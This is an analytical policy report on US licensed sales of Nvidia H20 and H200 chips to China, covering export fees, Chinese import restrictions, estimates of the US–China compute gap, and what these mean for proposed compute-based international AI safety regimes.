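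Buyers could probably absorb the H200 fee in today's market. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's October purchase at 437,350 yuan (roughly $67,000) a card, more than twice the assumed price. While both governments ration the chips, a lower price would not bring many more into China. The fee mostly divides the profit between Nvidia and the Treasury. The fee would reduce sales much more if Beijing opened the market and Chinese chipmakers had enough chips to compete on price.

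The fee could also reduce supply. Suppose Nvidia could sell a chip to a Chinese buyer for $30,000 or use the same factory capacity to earn $25,000 from a customer elsewhere. Nvidia would prefer the Chinese buyer without the fee, but the fee would cut its revenue from that sale to $22,500, so it would turn the buyer down unless the price rose above about $33,300. This is plausible because Nvidia is competing for capacity at TSMC to make its newer chips.

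ITIF's worry that the fee takes money from research matters less at current volumes. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China. The 25 per cent fee on those sales is $600 million, or about half of one per cent of revenue. The sales themselves also add little to Nvidia's research budget, which weakens the case for selling as much as it weakens the case against the fee.

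### How China responded to the H20

Washington began issuing H20 licences in July 2025. That month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the chip, and Nvidia denied building any. In September, according to ITIF, the Chinese government banned the country's companies from buying Nvidia's products.

Kress told investors in August that Nvidia might sell as much as $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if political tensions eased. The large orders never came, and VectorShift's summary of the company's November earnings call puts actual H20 sales for that quarter at about $50 million, one per cent of the $5 billion.

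ITIF reads this as proof that American bans had suited Beijing, which wanted to protect its own chipmakers. That may be right, but if Beijing will turn down American chips to protect Huawei, an American decision to sell cannot by itself keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

American officials had also said openly that they did not want China to replace American chips with its own. A reporter asked about these statements at a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in the summer of 2025. A strategy of dependence works best when the customer does not notice it, but the Chinese government already knew about this one from the news.

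### The debate over the H200

The H200 was harder for China to refuse because it was much better than any Chinese chip. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* describes how two economic ministries called in Alibaba and other companies in December 2025 to ask how many chips they needed. Officials reportedly saw any purchases as a "temporary measure" to ease a shortage of chips for training AI models, and considered tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought.

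Supporters of buying the H200 cared about speed. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told the magazine Caixin that domestic chips only matched the H20, and that the H200 was the best commercial choice. He dismissed the fear of being locked in to Nvidia, pointing out that China had once imported all its computers and later made its own.

Opponents mostly distrusted the supplier. The United States had barred the H20 without warning in April 2025, leaving companies that had planned around it exposed. Wang and Delach found the same worry in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, which argued that a temporary loosening of controls could not repair trust. Other commentators feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those firms needed large orders and feedback. Hu Xijin, a well-known media figure, called the H200 decision a "strategy in plain sight" to keep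 China using American chips and weaken its drive to make its own.

Chinese companies and their government could disagree about buying American chips even if they agree on the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gains 10 by building on Nvidia's chips if the supply lasts, and loses 15 if Washington cuts it off and the company has to move its software. The company should buy if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40 per cent, where the expected gain (0.6 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 15). The government also counts the damage to Chinese chipmakers. If that raises the loss to 40, it should allow the purchase only when the chance is below 20 per cent. Between 20 and 40 per cent, the company wants the chips and the government refuses them.

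American leverage over China depends on the threat of cutting off chip sales, but each cut-off makes Chinese buyers expect another. The H20 ban therefore weakened the dependence that H200 sales were meant to create eight months later.

### Two governments limiting the same trade

The American and Chinese governments held up the sales in turn. In early February 2026, after the Commerce Department had opened the way for licences, the State Department pressed for tighter terms and a national security review. By then Beijing had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies had not placed orders under those approvals. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible by July, when more buyers held American licences.

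Beijing had meanwhile become more restrictive. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne cites a July account that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). In August the government began granting import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

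On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Either government could have caused the halt. Huang had resigned five days earlier over a scandal that was hardening opinion in Congress, and Beijing was still refusing large shipments.

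### Deliveries and revenue

Nvidia's quarterly results are the best measure of its sales. The last column shows those sales multiplied by the announced rates, assuming that customs valued the chips at their selling price.

| Quarter ending | Chip | Licensed sales | Most the government could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 | None to China | Nothing |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | $7.5 million |
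| July 2026 | H200 | Under $890 million | $223 million |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

The July 2026 figure comes from *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), which reported that the first shipments made up less than one per cent of $89 billion in data-centre sales. The H200 duty could therefore have raised about $820 million at most. The government does not appear to have published what it collected. It may have collected nothing on the H20, because in late August 2025 it had still not issued a regulation requiring the 15 per cent share (Fortune, 2025).

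At $30,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy about 110,000 H200s. That is consistent with reports that several companies had received about 10,000 each by November, if many of the remaining chips were outside the mainland. But two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Those would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the $3.3 billion in sales that Nvidia reported. The sources may have been counting licences, since the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue. If 600,000 chips had passed through American customs, the duty would come to about $4.5 billion. The lower estimate deserves more weight because Nvidia is audited and its business depends on reporting its sales correctly.

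### Whether China builds its own anyway

Critics of the sales reply that Chinese buyers treat American chips as a stopgap and will replace them whatever Washington lets them buy. Beijing's conduct supports this view. Wang and Delach report that Beijing is subsidising local chipmaking with as much as $70 billion, and that Alibaba went ahead with its own advanced AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, while Nvidia was waiting for H200 approvals.

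China's output of AI chips falls short of its ambitions. In December 2025, a semiconductor consultant cited by Geopolitechs estimated Huawei's Ascend chip shipments at 500,000 to 1 million, mostly to government-backed buyers. Cambricon, a smaller rival, had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips that year and expected to ship about 150,000 in 2026. The consultant thought Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million chips, and said none of them used domestic chips as their main choice. These are one person's estimates. They are also a year old, so they don't include any capacity Chinese factories added in 2026, though the research firm Bernstein expected no meaningful expansion until about 2027.

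Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. ITIF notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with an Nvidia system that uses 72 chips. A million 910Cs would be enough for only about 2,600 CloudMatrix systems.

These figures undermine both sides' claims about money. Even if the cloud companies bought every Ascend and all of Cambricon's 2026 output, they would still be about 2.85 million chips short. The 580,000 approved H200s would fill about a fifth of that gap, ignoring differences in performance. Huawei could therefore sell everything it made with or without the H200 sales, so allowing them would take little money from it in the short run, and refusing them would not give it many more customers it could supply.

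Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. By October their orders for the RTX PRO 5500 had passed six million, twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027. The card meets American limits, so Washington earns no fee on it. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, and a later report put the share at about one per cent. Companies were also buying H200s through intermediaries, and many had rented American chips abroad until the November rule restricted this. If the administration mainly wanted Chinese developers to keep writing for CUDA, that rule worked against that aim.

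China's shortage of domestically made chips is due in good part to the ban on ASML selling certain machines to SMIC. China therefore depends on Nvidia partly because of Dutch and Japanese export controls, and that dependence would fade if those governments let China buy what it needs to make enough chips of its own. The American case for selling chips to China rests on the assumption that the allies will keep these controls in place.

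### What allies see

Allies have seen far more approvals than deliveries. The House committee published licences for 879,868 chips, and the president publicly announced his percentage. An ally would think from the licences that much of the denial of chips to China it was helping to maintain had gone, but from the deliveries that little had changed.

Washington's announcement of the chip sales raised suspicion of American motives before Beijing had decided how many chips to let in. The United States thus risked its credibility for perhaps $820 million in duties, less than a tenth of the $9 billion in sales that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. Even a much larger sum would not be worth it if the chip sales made the Dutch or Japanese less willing to withhold machines that China cannot get elsewhere.

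Small deliveries also make it harder to judge how firmly the allies are committed to their controls. The Netherlands kept its controls while China was receiving tens of thousands of H200s, but that does not show what it would do if China received hundreds of thousands. American officials could reassure the Dutch government by pointing out how few chips have arrived, but that would make it harder to argue that the sales are keeping China dependent on Nvidia.

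## How do licensed sales change forecasts of the compute gap?

Licensed sales have barely changed the compute gap so far because few of the chips have reached China. According to the newest estimates, the United States will end 2026 with about 11 times as much AI computing power as China has on its own territory. The ratio would be about 9 if China had received every chip the Commerce Department approved, and a little under 6 if it had received every chip companies asked to sell. Looser allied controls on chipmaking equipment could eventually give China more chips than the approved sales would, though probably not before 2029.

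### Four routes to one total

A forecast of the compute gap starts with a count of the chips available to each country. Chinese companies can buy foreign chips legally, obtain them through diversion (smuggling or front companies), rent them over a network, or buy chips made in China. The forecaster estimates how many chips come through each route, adds them up and divides the American total by the Chinese total. A forecast for a later year also needs a growth rate for each country.

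Researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria published in ChinaTalk in spring 2026, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as about 224,000. An H200 counts as one because it differs from the H100 mainly in its larger, faster memory.

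The unit ignores memory, so it can mislead. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, although it counts as less than a sixth of one. The figures also assume that software gets full use out of every chip, which makes Chinese chips look better than they are. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

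These are the newest estimates for each route that come with a range:

| Route | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Diversion | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

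The first three routes put about 2.02 million H100-equivalents inside China, and rented chips bring the total to 3.05 million. Zakaria's total was lower, at 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), because he used a lower figure for smuggling. His colleague Nick Corvino also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs. The two did not compare their work until they had finished, but Corvino warned in ChinaTalk that they might both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

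**Diversion.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first started with allegations of missing chips from indictments and press investigations, totalling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch put at about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80. The total varies eightfold across that range.

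Trade records give some independent support. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Documented purchases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

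**Remote access** is the least certain route. The largest item in Zakaria's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing goes to Chinese firms, and none would tell him. A May 2026 blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, that would be far more computing than China would get from all the H200s that companies asked to sell there.

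The November rule on rented chips will not affect totals for the end of 2026, because existing data centres have until mid-February to comply. If the rule eventually ended all such renting, China would lose about 1.03 million H100-equivalents by Zakaria's estimate, more than the 880,000 approved chips would add.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so half of its chips use slower memory. About 430,000 more use Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and Epoch expects this supply to run out in 2026. Huawei's output could therefore stall unless Chinese memory makers quickly replace the Korean supply.

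### The American total

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 count, based on customs records, that puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Applied to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, those shares give the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million, a ratio of about 7. The Chinese figure matches the sum of the first three routes, but the two counts are not fully independent because Zakaria took some of his numbers from Epoch.

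The ratio depends heavily on whose chips count as whose:

- **By owner**, it is about 13. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, leaving out smuggled chips.
- **By location**, it is about 7.
- **By user**, it is below 5, because Chinese firms also use rented chips abroad.

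Two forecasters who agree about every chip can therefore publish compute gaps that differ by a factor of nearly three. The calculations below measure the gap by chip location because H200 licences change where chips are.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers would add 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million. If the American share stays at 72 per cent, the United States would have 38.4 million at the end of 2026.

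### Three cases for the end of 2026

China starts 2026 with 2.02 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei adds Epoch's figure of 880,000 and smugglers add 480,000, as Epoch estimates they did in 2025, China will end the year with 3.38 million before any licensed sales. This total assumes that no chips wear out and leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, which had made about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total by Zakaria's count.

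Nvidia's accounts are consistent with sales of about 110,000 H200s. Commerce approved 879,868 chips of all kinds, and companies asked to sell 3.4 million. The table counts each chip as one H100-equivalent.

| Case | Licensed chips in China | China's total | Gap | Gap counting rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing delivered | 110,000 | 3.5 million | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| All approved chips delivered | 880,000 | 4.3 million | 9.0 | 7.3 |
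| All requested chips delivered | 3.4 million | 6.8 million | 5.7 | 4.9 |

The gap was about 7 at the end of 2025. To keep it at 7 in 2026, China would have needed about 2 million H200s, more than twice the number approved, so the gap would have widened even if every approved chip had arrived.

The first row may still overstate China's compute, because some of the chips Nvidia has sold are probably among those that had to stay outside the mainland. If a Chinese firm used those chips over a network, a forecaster could mistakenly count them twice, once as licensed sales and once as remote access.

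The second row probably overstates the effect, because not all the approved chips were H200s. The other 300,000 or so are unlikely to be mostly AMD's MI325X, because the rule in the Federal Register caps each product separately. Based on AMD's estimated sales, the MI325X cap is equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s. If the rest were as weak as the H20, the approvals would add about 625,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap would be 9.6.

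The cap also makes the third row unlikely. Egan and Sanders expected it to allow 850,000 H200s. Adding the MI325X brings the limit to about 890,000 chips, and the 3.4 million requested are nearly four times that. Even if Americans had bought every H200 sold, the cap on H200s would be only about one million. The administration could approve more, but TSMC would also have to make them. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 and uses two large pieces of silicon, while an H200 uses one. If every H200 took the place of half a B200, the American total would fall by about 3 million, and the gap in the third case would be 5.2.

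The uncertainty about smuggling is roughly as large as the effect of the approved sales. With almost none of the approved chips delivered, the gap is 12.3 if the amount smuggled by the end of 2025 was at the bottom of Epoch's range, and 8.7 if it was at the top. An American official therefore could not tell from China's estimated total compute whether the H200 approvals had mattered.

### How the published forecasts compare

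Most published forecasts came out in the months around the December 2025 announcement, before anyone knew how many chips would arrive.

| Forecast | American policy it assumed | Main result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2026 | Licences up to the cap, for H200s and MI325Xs only | China could gain the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, over twice its 2026 output | 879,868 chips approved, few delivered |
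| CFR, December 2025 | Sales return to Nvidia's old share of business in China | 3 million H200s would at least triple the compute China adds in 2026 | 3.4 million chips requested, about a quarter approved |
| IAPS, 2026 | Licences up to the cap | Over 250 per cent more than China's 2026 baseline | As for CNAS |
| IFP | Sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China | Refusing such sales protects the short-term American lead | Washington has not licensed Blackwell chips for China |
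| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Present controls stay | Huawei makes less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | Still the newest estimate |

The CFR figure comes from Chris McGuire's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. The IAPS figure comes from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. IFP is the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. All these groups except Epoch were arguing against the sales, so they had reason to show how much China might gain.

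The forecasts were based on the assumption that American policy would decide how many chips China received, which has not held. Egan and Sanders came very close to the number Washington later approved, although the approvals also covered other chips. None of the headline figures allowed for a Chinese refusal, even though Egan and Sanders described Beijing's reluctance to let H200s in and another contributor to the CFR article warned that China might reject them.

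Estimates of China's own chip output have also risen. For 2026, Egan and Sanders averaged forecasts from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and Bloomberg and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. SemiAnalysis expected memory to limit Huawei's output, and it has. But Huawei designed a chip around slower memory that Chinese firms could supply, and Epoch now puts Huawei's output at 880,000.

The sales add proportionally less to the higher baseline. The full cap of 890,000 H200s would have added 228 per cent to an output of 390,000, but would add only about 101 per cent to an output of 880,000. The IAPS figure implies a baseline below 356,000, so it must refer to a year's new chips. The same 890,000 H200s would add 44 per cent to the 2.02 million H100-equivalents that China already had.

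IAPS also calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, an American data centre, had in March 2026. By November, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, roughly four times the IAPS figure for March.

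The forecasts agree most closely on how far Huawei trails Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still expected its computing power to fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch used a different counting method and also estimated just under 4 per cent for 2026. It thinks the share could be around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

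### What looser equipment controls would add

All these forecasts of Huawei's output assume that the Netherlands and Japan keep withholding chipmaking equipment. If paid exceptions led them to stop, China could make more chips every year, while a licensed sale gives it a fixed number once.

The delay can be long because a Chinese factory has to order the machines, install them and raise its yield before it sells any extra chips. Chinese memory makers also reportedly have a three-year stockpile of lithography machines, so more of these machines might add little before 2029. Two years from the decision to the first extra chips seems a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, assumption.

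The number of years before the extra production overtakes a direct sale is then

T = d + S ÷ E

where d is the delay in years, S is the number of H100-equivalents sold directly, and E is the extra number that China makes each year.

The baseline for estimating E is Nvidia's output growing 2.5-fold each year, from 23 million in 2026 to about 144 million in 2028, with Huawei making 1 per cent as much, or 1.4 million. The first two scenarios below are illustrative. In the third, from Epoch, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China makes in 2028, which would raise Huawei's share to about 11 per cent. Smuggling memory differs from importing machines, but the result gives a rough idea of what China could make if memory were no longer scarce.

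| Scenario | Extra output a year | Time to pass 880,000 approved chips | Time to pass 3.4 million requested chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises by half | 0.7 million | 3.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Output triples | 2.8 million | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Tenfold extra memory | 14.4 million | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

If allies loosened their controls at the start of 2027 and China's output tripled, the extra production would overtake the approved sales in the spring of 2029. It would take only a few weeks to pass the roughly 110,000 H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold. This supports IFP's view, which recommended restricting chips to protect the American lead in the short term and pointed to equipment for the long term.

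Counting chips makes the equipment controls look more important, however, because it treats a chip made in 2029 as equal to one delivered in 2026. If world sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the same number of chips will be about a sixteenth as large a share of sales in 2029 as in 2026. To affect the gap as much as 880,000 chips in 2026, China would need almost 14 million in 2029. Only the third scenario provides that many. Sales growth may well slow before 2029, which would make Chinese production matter more.

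Whether the sales were worth the risk to allied cooperation depends largely on how the harm is measured. Suppose that allies would have kept their controls firm without the sales, and that loosening them would let China make an extra 2.8 million H100-equivalents a year for five years from 2029, or 14 million in total. If harm is measured by the number of chips, a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of loosening would do as much harm as the 110,000 chips sold. If each year's chips are weighted by their share of world sales, the rise would have to be about 37 points. Dutch conduct so far gives no reason to think the chance has risen by as much as 37 points, but a one-point rise cannot be ruled out on that evidence.

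Older machines would also help less over time. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. By then Huawei's main problem will be its weak processors. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area, and SMIC could catch up only with the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch have most reason to withhold. A partial loosening would therefore probably let China make more chips without making them much better.

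### From a compute gap to a gap in models

The compute gap can be expressed as a time lag, meaning how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now. If the leader has G times as much compute and its stock grows by a factor of g each year, the lag is ln G ÷ ln g years. The American stock is projected to grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 2026, so an 11-fold gap is a lag of about 2.4 years. Delivering all the approved chips would shorten the lag by two or three months, and delivering all the requested chips would shorten it by about eight months.

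Chinese models do not appear to be more than two years behind American ones. *US vs China*, a website that compiles statistics on the two countries, cites the Stanford AI Index 2026 for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between their best models. In early 2023 the gap was 17.5 to 31.6 points, depending on the test. The gap between models narrowed while the United States kept a large lead in compute.

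A national total is a poor guide to how much compute a single developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, almost as much as there was in all of China. But OpenAI used about half of that to serve customers. A Chinese developer with far fewer users can use a larger share of its chips for training, and can learn from research that American companies have already published. Test scores may also understate the capability gap, because they cover only released models and tend to bunch together near the top of a scale.

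A leading developer such as DeepSeek may have only a small share of its country's compute. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is around 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's total, though DeepSeek has other chips too. Liang has also publicly named American chip controls as the biggest constraint on Chinese AI, so he evidently still thinks compute matters.

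A country's compute is probably a better predictor of how widely it can use its AI models than of how good its best model is, because each additional user or AI agent needs more compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch. That revenue gap is much closer to the compute gap than to the gap in test scores. IAPS estimates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. Nvidia may already have sold China that many H200s, but any still in Hong Kong warehouses can't serve users, and people who run agents all day need far more compute than people who ask a few questions.

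## What does this mean for a safety regime that relies on control of compute?

A compute-based safety regime is an agreement to limit or monitor dangerous AI development by controlling who has chips and how they use them. No governments have set one up, so the H200 sales have not violated one. But such a regime would attract members largely by withholding chips from anyone who refused its rules, and a buyer that can get the same chips for a fee has much less reason to accept those rules.

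### What the proposals ask of chip suppliers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI controls modeled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would write safety rules and check that countries follow them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear plants. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the AI agency had not found compliant, just as Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries outside the IAEA's safeguards. A country that later complied could start buying the chips.

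The agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to refuse to supply. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also expects refusal to work quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and buyers have to replace them. The suppliers would have their own reasons to join, since a government that regulates AI at home does not want to supply a "compute haven" whose developers ignore the rules and undercut its own developers.

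With so few suppliers, one government's exceptions matter a great deal. If the United States sold Nvidia's chips to a country outside the agreement, the other four could do little about it in the short run. They could refuse to sell the buyer machines or memory, but that would affect only the chips it might make later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop any training run above a set size, anywhere. It draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Supplier states would limit how many chips their factories make, register each chip, check buyers and control exports. Wassenaar is a poor model for export controls because each member decides its own sales, so a regime that copied this procedure would let any supplier make an exception alone.

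Controlling compute depends on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and could start at once if governments let them in. Or the chips could report their own location. Both methods require tracking each chip from the factory, so smuggling undermines both. The paper adds that export controls make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. The H200 sales do little to change how many governments are needed, because China already had about 2 million H100-equivalents and any serious agreement would need its cooperation.

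A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore but running in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server.

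Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 possible controls by how close engineers are to being able to use them. They include:

| Control | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Gives each chip an identifier and records its owners | Near-term |
| Location check | Times a chip's replies to known servers | Near-term, in software |
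| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Expiring operating licence | Slows or stops a chip unless an authority renews it | Needs research |
| Approval by several governments | Blocks a large training run until every party signs | Speculative |

The on-chip controls that a treaty would most need are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips with these controls to come into use. On that timeline, if work began in December 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then a regime would have to rely on inspections and export licences, so its strength would depend on whether officials were willing to refuse sales.

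### Who is asking for such controls

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. Its central request names no particular tool, but any tool for pacing AI development across countries would probably involve chips.

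Amodei has been more specific. In September he called for a slower pace in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November he proposed legislation in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins training an advanced model or starts using one internally;
- outside testing, with government power to block a dangerous model;
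- independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement;
- a limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States can slow down safely if it also blocks shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stops Chinese firms from using data centres remotely.

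Amodei's plan needs the United States to keep a lead large enough that it can give some of it up. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by about two months, from November to January. Delivering all the approved chips would have shortened China's lag in total compute by two or three months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because China lags much less in model capability than in compute, but chip sales and voluntary delays both reduce the same lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial reason to want the sales stopped.

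The White House has shown less interest in binding rules. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). That month it also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

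### What the approved chips could train

Several governments have used the number of operations in a training run as a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model might be. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the line that had emerged by 2024 for extra scrutiny. The number of H200s needed to cross that line in 90 days follows from three figures:

1. An H200 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.
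2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training achieves 40 per cent of the peak, or about 396 trillion a second.
3. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by 3.08 × 10^21 gives about 32,500 chips. The run would need about 43,300 chips if efficiency were 30 per cent, and about 26,000 if it were 50 per cent.

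If all 75,000 chips licensed for Alibaba were H200s, the company could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. Tencent's 150,000 would take about 20 days and Baidu's 43,000 about 68. Even the 4,000 chips approved for the carmaker BYD could complete a run of 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, in about 73 days. Reuters did not report which model of chip each company was cleared to buy, so these times are the shortest that the licences would allow.

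However, few of the chips have arrived. A run of 10^26 operations would take almost ten months on the roughly 10,000 that Tencent received in August.

A run of this size is also no longer at the frontier. Belfield cites a projection that developers could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would take about 65 million H200s for 90 days. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes too high to catch the people it is meant for. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly.

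Smuggling has done more than licences to make such runs possible for China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were in China at the end of 2025, enough for about 20 of these 90-day runs at once. Any regime would have to find those chips before it could inspect them.

### How a price weakens the offer

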